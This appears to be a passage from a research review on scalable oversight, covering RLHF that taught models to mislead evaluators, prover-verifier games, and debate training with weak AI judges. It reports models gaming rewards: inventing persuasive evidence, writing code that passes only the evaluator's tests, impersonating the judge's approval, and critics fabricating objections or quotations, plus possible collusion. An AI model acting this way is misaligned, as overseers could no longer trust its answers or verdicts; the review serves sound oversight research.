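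In the first row, people ended up wrong more than half the time. The false-positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the policy got wrong, roughly 100 in each comparison.

These figures also show where the extra approval came from. Each additional approval of a wrong output raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while each additional rejection of a right output lowers approval and raises the error rate. If correctness stays constant, the rise in wrongly approved outputs, as a share of all outputs, is therefore

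½ (rise in approval + rise in error rate).

For programming, approvals of wrong programs rose by 14.35 points, which was almost all of the increase in approval. With general preferences, approvals of wrong answers made up 8.4 points of the 9.4-point increase. With the task-specific reward, approvals of wrong answers rose by 10.8 points, while approvals of correct answers fell by 4.8.

The evaluators still took care after the policies were trained. They used their full three minutes on the reading task with both the trained and untrained policies, and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). Before training, the reading policy's evidence for wrong answers was sometimes irrelevant, and its arguments often contradicted themselves. After training, it invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently. The trained programming policy wrote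 code that was harder to read but passed simple tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained policy's program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test, although it passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies with rewards based on the correct answers or the full set of tests. Correctness improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the errors more persuasive.

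They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It separated bad outputs from good ones almost perfectly (AUC 0.993) on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on the RLHF policy. The detector's success on the deliberately flawed model therefore did not carry over to errors that RLHF had made persuasive.

### What the reward model could not see

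Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs may explain much of this result. In the reading task, the reward models received the question, the answers and the argument, but not the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

The policy usually lacked the evidence as well. The training code cut passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 88.6% of the shortened training passages lacked enough information to answer the question. In their reruns of the original code, trained policies chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. Training under these conditions can teach a policy to argue better, but is unlikely to make its answers more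 accurate.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with general preferences, giving the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1 8B, which can read longer texts, had the policy reason before answering, and told the reward model which quotations were genuine. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the missing and shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original decline may therefore also have depended on the older model or the prompts.

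This reanalysis did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the corrected policy would still mislead people when it was wrong. It also did not retrain policies with the task-specific reward or on the programming task. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on that task.

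In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues said they had deliberately left out the passage to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. They pointed out that judges in earlier debate studies could not read the story either, and that shortened inputs are common in reinforcement learning software. They still considered the misleading behaviour unintended because they had not prompted the policy to deceive or explicitly rewarded it for deception, but they accepted that the line between intended and unintended behaviour is debatable.

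The comparison with debate is limited because those judges had verified quotations and, in debates, an opponent's case to compare, while the reward models in this study had neither. The reading result is therefore better evidence about training against an uninformed judge than about RLHF in general. It still matters for oversight because the evaluators were misled even though they had the passage. Arguments that a policy learns to use on a judge who lacks the evidence can also persuade people who have the evidence but little time to use it.

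### Training a model to write checkable solutions

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues studied the opposite problem, in which the reward is accurate but people struggle to check the result. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimized ones.

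The control experiment by Wen and colleagues fits this finding on the reading task. When they rewarded the policy only for correct answers, its arguments remained unconvincing and evaluators often chose "not sure". A reward for the answer alone does not train the policy to explain it well.

To keep solutions legible, meaning easy for people to check, Kirchner and colleagues trained a large "prover" against a small "verifier" over several rounds.

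1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using problems with known answers. Its examples come from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, in equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
2. The prover then trains with PPO in two roles, set by its prompt. The "helpful" role earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that do.
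3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, return both models to their original weights and start the next round.

Incorrect solutions that one verifier accepted become training data for the next. The goal is a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and rejects every incorrect solution that a similar prover could write (soundness). Kirchner and colleagues prove that an ideal version of the game reaches equilibrium exactly when both conditions hold. The proof assumes provers that can produce any solution, so it doesn't guarantee that training real models will reach that equilibrium.

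The reward depends on *v*, the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for solutions to the same problem in the same role. If *v* is zero or negative, the reward is −1. If *v* is positive, the prover gets *v* when the solution suits its role and −*v* when it does not. In the helpful role, for example, a solution with *v* = 1.5 gets 1.5 if it is correct and −1.5 if it is wrong, while a correct solution that scores below average gets −1.

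Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put the role first, with a fixed penalty for any solution that did not match it. Under this reward, the two roles developed different styles, so the verifier could probably recognize the sneaky solutions without checking the mathematics. With the reward they chose instead, a very small classifier could tell the roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but only about as well as chance in the last round.

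### Accuracy and legibility after training

In the main human study, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgments, with 45 seconds for each solution. They judged the helpful prover's solutions from the end of training about as accurately as the original model's. By then, the prover had achieved half of the accuracy gain that came from rewarding correct answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model rewarded only for correct answers. The accuracy lost in exchange for legibility is called the legibility tax.

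Later verifiers were also harder to fool. The researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack them for up to 8,000 steps. After the first round, no attack succeeded against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, but some still worked until the fifth round against verifiers with a thousandth of it.

Training became unstable when the verifier was much smaller than the prover, with a ten-thousandth of the compute, and the verifier did not become more robust when the two had equal compute. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier can be too weak to check solutions, or so similar to the prover that the prover can easily predict its mistakes. They could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

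The sneaky solutions also seemed to become harder for people to judge, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could have lowered their accuracy on the later rounds.

### Which difference protects the human judge

The two studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Wen and colleagues | Kirchner and colleagues |
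|---|---|---|
| Ground truth in the main training rewards | None for reading; two easy tests for programming | A known answer for every problem |
| Judge during training | Fixed | Retrained every round |
| Trained adversary | None | The sneaky prover |
| What the judge sees | No passage for reading; two test results for programming | The whole problem and solution |
| Human accuracy after training | Lower | About the same as before |

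Another experiment by Kirchner and colleagues helps separate these differences. They removed the roles and rewarded the prover only with the verifier's score, as in ordinary RLHF. In each round, they trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, then used its outputs to help retrain the verifier. Provers generally took longer to exploit later verifiers. The verifiers also became better at picking a correct solution from a set in which half were correct, a form of best-of-n test. But people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions.

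Retraining can therefore make an AI judge more robust without making outputs easier for people to check. Solutions may stay legible because the roles link reward to correctness. This comparison also relies on the flawed pilot study, so it is only suggestive.

The method is limited because it requires problems with known answers, and oversight is hardest when nobody knows the answer. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility learned on checkable problems will carry over to other tasks, but they trained on only one dataset and did not test whether it does.

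Training separate models for accuracy and legibility may avoid the legibility tax. Kim and Lee trained one model to solve problems, then a second to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answers. On grade-school mathematics, the solver was 57.0% accurate and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their own version of the original game. They did not test the solutions on people, so it is unclear whether the rewriting helps human judges.

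### Few later studies with people

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 test human judges on trained models. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), measured persuasion rather than the accuracy of verdicts. Its three experiments tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Post-training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting up to 27%. Where either method increased persuasion, it also made the models' claims less accurate.

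A prompted test would therefore have shown the right direction for both effects but, at these maximum values, only about half the gain in persuasiveness. The study doesn't measure how well people can spot a wrong answer, since they were not judging answers against a known truth.

Other recent work replaces the human judge with a model. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from London's Old Bailey court. A larger Qwen model played the juror, and the main reward was the increase in the juror's stated probability of conviction. When the juror started at 10%, the 4B prosecutor's average increase grew from 49 to 86 percentage points over 100 GRPO steps. The number of invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

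Some of these claims were probably not deliberate lies, because the trained prosecutors became worse at recognizing their own inventions. In tests by Wei and colleagues, the inventions also became easier for a fixed version of the prosecutor to spot. A human juror might have rejected such obvious inventions, so results from a simulated juror could overstate how well this strategy would work on people.

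## Debate training in which the critic learned to exploit the judge

Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater the answer it had to defend, so their experiment could not show whether debate training improves a model's own answers. In 2026, researchers in MATS, a mentorship programme for AI safety, trained a model that chose its own answers. The answers improved, but the judge's verdicts got worse. Kenton and colleagues mention this concurrent experiment in their 2026 paper.

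### Mathematics debates with a weak judge

The MATS researchers used the harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics questions, with no hidden text. Qwen3-30B-A3B played both proposer and critic, and a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether the solution was valid. The two-turn debate ended after the critic's first response, while the four-turn debate added a reply from the proposer and another from the critic.

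As baselines, the researchers trained the same model with open consultancy and with RLVR. They expected proposer accuracy to be lowest with consultancy and highest with RLVR, and the results with the Llama judge matched this. Accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run, and both versions of debate scored between the two baselines.

They then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge too. At the start of training, this judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly, so rewarding its verdicts was close to rewarding correct answers. The four runs were hard to tell apart.

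In the four-turn run with the Llama judge, judge accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The transcripts show that the critic caused this by learning to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional terms, for example by insisting that it fell short of a complete proof. The critic also learned to begin by agreeing that the solution looked correct and then call it incorrect in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Although the Qwen judge had a near-perfect score before training, it still drifted in the same direction, but more slowly and not as far.

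### How answers improve while verdicts get worse

The training algorithm ran eight debates on each problem and computed advantages much as GRPO does, but without dividing by the standard deviation. It compared the proposer's rewards only with one another, and likewise for the critic's, so the proposer could keep learning even if the judge rejected most of its solutions.

Suppose six of the eight solutions are correct, and the proposer earns 1 if the judge accepts its solution and 0 otherwise. The figures below are invented.

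| | Before the critic learns to attack | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the judge accepts a correct solution | 90% | 45% |
| Chance the judge accepts a wrong solution | 50% | 5% |
| Average reward | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Average advantage of a correct solution | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Average advantage of a wrong solution | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Judge accuracy | 80% | 57.5% |

The critic has lowered the chance of acceptance by 45 points for both correct and incorrect solutions, so the advantages stay the same and the proposer still learns to prefer correct solutions. Judge accuracy falls because most of the solutions are correct, so most of the extra rejections are mistakes. A judge that rejected everything would be right only as often as the proposer was wrong, so its accuracy would fall further as the proposer improved.

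Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a general form of this argument for GRPO. They define *J* as the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer minus the chance that it accepts a wrong one. In the table, *J* is 0.4 in both columns. If *p* is the share of wrong answers, their model of training gives

d*p*/d*t* = −*η* (*J*/*σ*) *p*²(1 − *p*)²,

where *η* is the learning rate and *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. Wrong answers become rarer whenever *J* is positive and more common whenever it is negative. The judge's errors change the speed of learning, but they reverse its direction only if the judge accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones. When Rad and colleagues added random errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python, accuracy rose or fell on either side of *J* = 0, as the model predicts.

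Training can tolerate many random wrongful rejections. In coding runs from *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the checker rejected half of the correct programs and accepted 5% of the wrong ones. The policy's best score was 0.896, compared with 0.892 when both error rates were 5%, although each figure comes from a single seed. This may help explain why debate did better than consultancy with the Llama judge. A harsh critic makes the judge reject good work, but it also makes the judge less likely to accept a wrong solution from the proposer.

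This tolerance has limits. If the judge accepted 5% of correct solutions and 1% of wrong ones, *J* would still be positive, but the judge would reject every solution in about 72% of groups like the one above, and the proposer would learn nothing from those problems.

A positive average can also hide problems on particular tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the theory with coding tests that were already flawed, and wrong programs did not become more common overall. But nearly half of the reward that the tests gave by mistake went to programs with real bugs, and these cases were concentrated on certain tasks.

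The errors in both coding studies also came from checkers that did not adapt to the policy. In debate, the critic trains too, and it gets the most reward by overturning verdicts that would have gone to the proposer. Many of those verdicts are for correct solutions, so nothing in the critic's reward keeps *J* above zero. The MATS runs lasted about 100 steps, too short to show whether the gap would eventually have closed.

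### Why the critic attacked everything

The MATS researchers blame the rules of the debate more than the models for the critic's behaviour. The critic was rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, whether or not it was, and gained nothing by being honest. It also spoke last in both versions. The researchers expect similar behaviour with other models and tasks.

As the proposer improves, the critic faces more correct solutions, which it can defeat only by making false objections. The rebuttal didn't solve this problem, because the critic could wait until after it to attack. The prompted critics studied by Elasky and colleagues were free to agree with the proposer, and they mostly erred by being too lenient. A developer who tested only prompted critics might therefore prepare for leniency instead of false objections.

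To repair the protocol, the researchers suggest heavily penalizing the critic if the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, and having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether such changes would make the protocol sound or whether subtler tricks would replace the old ones. The penalty would give the proposer a reason to call every objection spurious, so someone would have to decide which ones are. If the same judge decides, the critic may be able to mislead it about this as well.

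*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a forum discussion of the project, opens with a post recommending a rule from American competitive debating that bars speakers from introducing new arguments in their closing speeches. Ethan Elasky, who led the prompted study of code and puzzles, proposes that an argument must come in a debater's first speech or respond directly to something new. In debates that explore a tree of claims, he would also let either side give up some reward for another round, so that a proposer could answer a late false objection. He notes that simultaneous statements alone would still let both sides save arguments for the end.

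These rules would stop a critic from agreeing first and attacking later. They would do less to prevent a false objection made at the first opportunity, which a critic can also use in a two-turn debate. Elasky also points out that a critic in this protocol has little reason to concede unless conceding earns it some reward.

### How much the mathematics runs show

The evidence that debate improved answers more than consultancy is weak. It comes from one set of runs with a single random seed, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. The debaters' prompts also told them to seek the truth, and no run tested the effect of this instruction. No run used a frozen critic, so the gain over consultancy might come from having a critic at all rather than from training it.

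The debates may also have been affected by the 768-token limit on each piece of text, including the private reasoning before a speech. This leaves little room to check a competition problem line by line, and a critic that can't find a specific error may do better with general condemnation. Longer reasoning might have made the critics more accurate, or it might have made their false objections more convincing.

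The evidence that the critic exploited the judge is stronger. The exploitation appeared with two judges of very different ability, the transcripts show how it worked, and the critic's reward gives a clear reason for it. Developers who use only the proposer's answers may accept a judge that becomes too harsh. The exploitation matters more if they also rely on the judge's verdicts or want the critic to review other work, because this training has made the verdicts and the critic less reliable.

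Before training, the researchers used prompted debates to choose prompts under which correct solutions tended to earn more reward. They suggest that the prompts and initial weights set the starting point for training, while the order of speeches and the reward rule determine what behavior it can produce. With enough training, the influence of the prompts may fade. A critic that behaves well in a test because of a careful prompt could therefore still have an incentive to behave badly later.

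### Replacing the critic with an estimator

In prover-estimator debate, the second player instead states how likely each of its opponent's claims is to be true, and it loses reward for estimates that are too high or too low. A player that dismissed every claim would do badly against a truthful opponent.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol designed to deal with obfuscated arguments, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater splits a false claim into many smaller ones so that neither side can find the false part. For example, a debater might claim that a large number is prime when it is the product of two secret primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so both debaters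 know that at least one range does contain a factor. But finding that range means factoring the number, which may be practically impossible.

The new protocol proceeds as follows.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the claim into subclaims.
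3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. If they don't fit its earlier probability, and the prover named the right direction, the prover can expect a reward.
4. The prover chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and they repeat the process.
5. In the last round, the judge rules on the remaining claim directly.

In the last round, the prover says whether the estimator's probability *p* is too low (*s* = 1), too high (*s* = −1) or about right (*s* = 0). The prover's reward is *s*(*v* − *p*), where *v* is 1 if the judge finds the claim true and 0 if not, and the estimator receives the opposite amount. If the estimator says 90% and the prover says this is too high, the prover earns 0.9 if the judge finds the claim false and loses 0.1 if the judge finds it true. When 90% is an accurate estimate, the prover's expected reward is zero.

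An estimator can therefore resist an obfuscated argument without finding its flaw. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each a 90% probability of being true, and the prover has no reliable way to gain an advantage.

### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee depends on the prover having a stable argument, meaning that small errors in the subclaims cannot greatly affect the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most *ρε*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of them do, *ρ* is 4. For a 100-step proof, *ρ* is 100 because an error in any step breaks the proof.

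An honest prover with a stable argument, and the ability to answer its own subclaims, can expect a reward of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on nearly all questions, where *d* is the number of times it breaks down a claim. Against any prover, some estimator can hold the average reward to at most

P(correct)/*ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*,

where P(correct) is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and *η* is now a small margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. Ignoring that margin, a prover that is right 80% of the time can earn at most 80% of what an always-honest prover can secure. The prover's best strategy is then to answer almost every question correctly, provided that the estimator always plays close to its best response.

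The difference in reward can be very small. With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 3, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is only 1/256. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but it constructs one with a procedure that needs the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this procedure cannot be run in practice, so ordinary training would have to find a similar estimator some other way.

The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the definition of stability in the original theorem. Barnes, commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), was impressed by the theory but did not think it should greatly change views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The protocol protects against them partly by rejecting unstable arguments, including honest ones. In the post, Brown-Cohen and Irving called a working training setup the biggest open experimental question.

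### Training a 1B prover and estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to build one. They used QuALITY questions and separate copies of Llama 3.2 1B as prover and estimator. Two larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, supplied the ground-truth labels for the subclaims. They trained the estimator in every iteration to bring its probabilities closer to these labels, and trained the prover with GRPO in every fifth iteration.

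The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the original model barely changed. Short runs with 3B and 8B models also showed no clear learning. In a sample debate from the 3B run, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout.

Guan and Hou conclude that the agents either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative behaviour. They attribute this to a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn, and say that scale alone does not explain the failure.

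Guan and Hou's results support a narrower conclusion, because a prover whose KL divergence stays flat has barely changed and so can't have learned a new way to exploit the estimator. They say that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. In the MATS runs, by contrast, training clearly changed the critic, and its new behaviour won more verdicts.

The training was also very short. The 1B prover was updated every fifth iteration for at most 100 iterations, so it received no more than 20 updates. The estimator was updated more often, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise, so that the prover would face a nearly optimal opponent at each update. But the estimator never came close to optimal, so the experiment did not meet the theorem's conditions.

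The debate's incentives also can't explain why the estimator failed to learn, because it was trained by ordinary supervised learning on labelled subclaims, which is more help than the theoretical protocol provides. Its failure suggests that the model was too small, the subclaims too incoherent or the labels too noisy. An estimator that always outputs 50% should also be easy to beat. Under the protocol's final-round rule, a prover that could correctly classify the remaining claim as true or false could earn 0.5 every time by naming the right direction. A 1B model may not have been able to do this, despite the incentive.

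Guan and Hou list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates as limitations, and say that they did not measure obfuscation and that their results don't refute the protocol. Their experiments with larger models do little to rule out scale as the cause, since the 8B run completed only 120 iterations in four days.

Their planned follow-up could distinguish between these explanations. They would check that the labels are reliable, train the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, then freeze it and train the prover against it. If a capable prover then learned to earn more reward without giving more correct answers, that would be much stronger evidence of a structural mismatch.

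## Debate training that reduced reward hacking

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more encouraging result. They trained a model through debate with a weaker judge, and the judge's verdicts stayed much more reliable than when they trained the same model without a critic. The model's answers also became more accurate and remained so. Like the MATS researchers, they used proposer-critic debate on mathematics problems, but their problems were hard enough that the starting model got about a third of them wrong.

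### The players and their rewards

The policy was a supervised fine-tuned model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below that accuracy and soon passed it, so for most of training the judge was grading a model that was better at the task.

In the single-player baseline, the proposer wrote a solution and the judge ruled on it directly. In the main version of debate, a critic responded to the solution before the judge ruled, and a longer version added a rebuttal from the proposer. In every version, the judge decided only whether the proposer's final answer was correct. The researchers used the reference answers to measure accuracy and to train an RLVR model for comparison, but not to reward the debaters.

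The judge voted eight times on each transcript. The proposer's reward, *r*, was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − *r*. As in the MATS experiment, the critic therefore gained whenever a solution was rejected, whether or not it was wrong. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. These limits didn't cover the critic's private reasoning.

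One model played both proposer and critic, with a different prompt for each role. For each problem, the training procedure picked a turn at random and generated the earlier turns once. It then sampled several alternatives for the chosen turn, continued the debate from each one to a verdict, and updated the model only on those alternatives. In a two-turn debate, about half of each batch therefore trained the model as proposer and the rest trained it as critic.

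Only the proposer's first answer would be used in practice. In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues say the critic should make the strongest case it can against a solution, even a correct one, like a highly motivated defence attorney. They would accept a critic that lies as long as the proposer learns to give correct answers.

### Measuring the judge

To track the judge, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It combines four counts: correct answers accepted (*TP*), wrong answers rejected (*TN*), wrong answers accepted (*FP*) and correct answers rejected (*FN*). The formula is

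MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

The invented figures below show how it behaves when 75 of 100 answers are correct.

| Hypothetical judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 85% | 0.58 |
| Misled by the proposer | 74 of 75 | 22 of 25 | 77% | 0.24 |
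| Misled by the critic | 40 of 75 | 2 of 25 | 63% | 0.40 |

The judge in the second row accepts almost every answer. Because most of the answers are correct, its accuracy drops by only 8 points, but its MCC falls by more than half. The MCC also falls when a critic makes the judge too harsh, so it can show exploitation by either player.

The MCC is closely related to Rad and colleagues' *J*, the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer minus the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If *p* is the share of answers that are wrong and *q* is the share that the judge accepts, then

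MCC = *J* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / (*q*(1 − *q*))).

The MCC always has the same sign as the difference in average reward between correct and incorrect answers. When the MCC is falling but still positive, correct answers still earn more reward on average, though the margin is usually shrinking.

### A steadier judge and better answers

In the single-player runs, the judge's MCC fell steadily while the reward rose. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked early and then declined. With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy rose more slowly, levelled off about 40% of the way through training and remained near its peak.

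| Training method | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Single player with AI judge | 3 | 72.6% |
| Debate with AI judge | 4 | 74.7% |
| RLVR | 1 | 77.3% |

Before rounding, RLVR's accuracy was 4.67 points above the single-player baseline's, and debate's was 2.11 points above it. Debate therefore recovered 2.11/4.67, or about 45%, of the accuracy lost by training on the judge's verdicts instead of the correct answers.

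That percentage is quite uncertain because it depends on a single RLVR run. The lower end of the 95% interval for RLVR is 75.85%, and if that were its true peak, the same debate result would recover about 66% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues also calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak of the two judge-based methods. They acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent evidence. The comparison may also slightly favour debate because the researchers took the best stretch of each run, and a long plateau offers more chances for a lucky stretch than a brief peak.

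They consider the stable accuracy more important than the 2-point gain, because a developer without correct answers could not have known when to stop the single-player run. They also conclude that the main benefit of debate appears during training. Their 2024 study of prompted models had found little or no benefit from debate when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. The judge could see everything here too, but the difference between the methods grew as the single-player model learned to mislead the judge, so a test before training would have missed most of that difference.

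Two attempts to help the judge without using a critic made the results worse. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, the policy learned to exploit it faster. Asking the proposer for short, numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper.

### What the players learned

The single-player model learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. It did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by the time training was 60% complete. In one example, the problem was to find how many orders a secretary might type the remaining letters in after lunch. The model answered 128, then added notes in which the critic found no flaws and the judge called the logic clean. The actual judge accepted the answer, although the model had overlooked that the last letter might already have been typed, or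 might arrive partway through the afternoon's typing.

The prompts may have encouraged this trick. They told the proposer that an opponent would scrutinise its solution, but in the single-player version no opponent replied, so nothing contradicted the approval that the proposer invented. The judge also became less careful during these runs, and its evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

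In debate, the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally claimed that a problem was flawed, but it didn't develop the impersonation seen in the baseline. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely later. It learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which the judge found convincing. It also learned to quibble over wording, for example asking whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but this seldom won a majority of the votes.

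The critic learned these habits whether it was prompted to confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest evidence against every solution. This supports the MATS researchers' view that rewards can eventually outweigh a careful prompt. The judge was warned that the critic would look for flaws even in correct solutions, which may have made the judge harder to mislead.

Tricks for persuading the judge seem to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. With RLVR, the reward was much higher on the training problems than on held-out ones, but the gap was much smaller when the reward came from the judge. Training on only a fifth of the problems widened the RLVR gap far more than the single-player gap. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a policy may be able to exploit the same weakness in the judge on almost any problem, whereas different problems require different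 mathematics. If so, a policy could learn a trick from a few problems on which the judge is easily misled and then use it on all the others.

### When a rebuttal helps

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve a problem by itself. The judge's MCC held up best in debates with a rebuttal, less well in two-turn debates and worst with a single player. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, it came close to the accuracy of two-turn debate with the standard judge.

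With the standard judge, the rebuttal gave no advantage, as Elasky and colleagues had found with prompted models. So the prediction that one critique is enough held for a judge that could check the mathematics itself, but failed for one that had to rely on the debaters.

The transcripts with the weakened judge are less reassuring than the accuracy figures. The critic mostly bluffed, making up quotations from the solution or falsely accusing the proposer of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. In the rebuttal, the proposer responded with capital letters and accusations of its own. Still, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it had read a rebuttal, perhaps because the proposer could challenge a made-up quotation.

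### Instructions to mislead

In another test, the prompt told the proposer to give a wrong final answer and hide the mistake. Early in training it complied, sometimes so clumsily that it mentioned its instructions in the solution. With more training it learned to ignore the prompt, and its peak accuracy was close to that of a proposer with the normal prompt. Kenton and colleagues think this happened because solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win than constructing a convincing error.

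The single-player model also learned to ignore the instruction, so debate was not necessary for this. With debate, however, accuracy peaked higher and the judge remained more reliable. The researchers describe the test as relatively mild. A model can learn to override a prompt without losing a habit that earlier training built into its weights, and the researchers left such learned misbehaviour to future work.

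Another version of the critic was told to cause the wrong verdict by defending wrong solutions and attacking correct ones. With the weakened judge, this critic fabricated errors throughout training and the judge's MCC was worse, though the proposer's accuracy was about the same. Training may not have removed the attacks on correct solutions because they match the critic's reward, whereas defending wrong solutions would lower it.

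A critic that defends wrong solutions is in effect colluding with the proposer. Kenton and colleagues note that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try to win. They therefore see debate as a way to train models that are not yet misaligned enough to collude, and expect it to work less well as a safeguard against models that are.

### Rewarding the critic for the truth

If a critic wins by attacking correct solutions, an obvious remedy is to reward it for correct verdicts instead. To test whether the model could learn from such a reward, the researchers froze the proposer and trained only the critic, basing its reward on the correct answers. In one version, the critic was rewarded for classifying each solution correctly. In the other, it was rewarded when the judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to defend correct solutions as well as expose wrong ones.

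The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well, but its ability to convince the judge improved only slowly. The rewards for these two tasks are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that the critic could often recognise the right verdict without being able to persuade the judge. The judge may have been too reluctant to change its mind, or its votes may have been too noisy for the critic to learn from.

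The rules of the task could also be part of the problem. The judge evaluates only the final answer, and a flawed solution can still reach the right answer, so finding a flawed step doesn't prove the answer wrong. The judge may then have to solve the problem itself, and the critic has to persuade the judge of an answer the judge can't easily check. This removes some of the theoretical advantage of debate.

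### Word limits on the critic

Debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues restricted the critic. In preliminary runs without word limits, the critic's responses grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed. They write that "hacking the judge is probably the default result from training with debate" unless developers add measures to restrict the players.

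The paper attributes the imbalance to the order of play. The critic can adapt its attack to the proposer's solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that will withstand whatever the critic says. Even with word limits, the critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. At 150 words, the longest limit tested, the critic sometimes dominated the debate, although the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

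A developer could notice that a critic wins nearly every debate without knowing any of the correct answers, because the pattern would be visible in the rewards. But an even split of wins doesn't mean that the right side is winning. A word limit also deals only with a bias towards length, so a judge with a different weakness may need a different rule. And a limit of 150 words may be too short to explain a subtle error to a weak judge.

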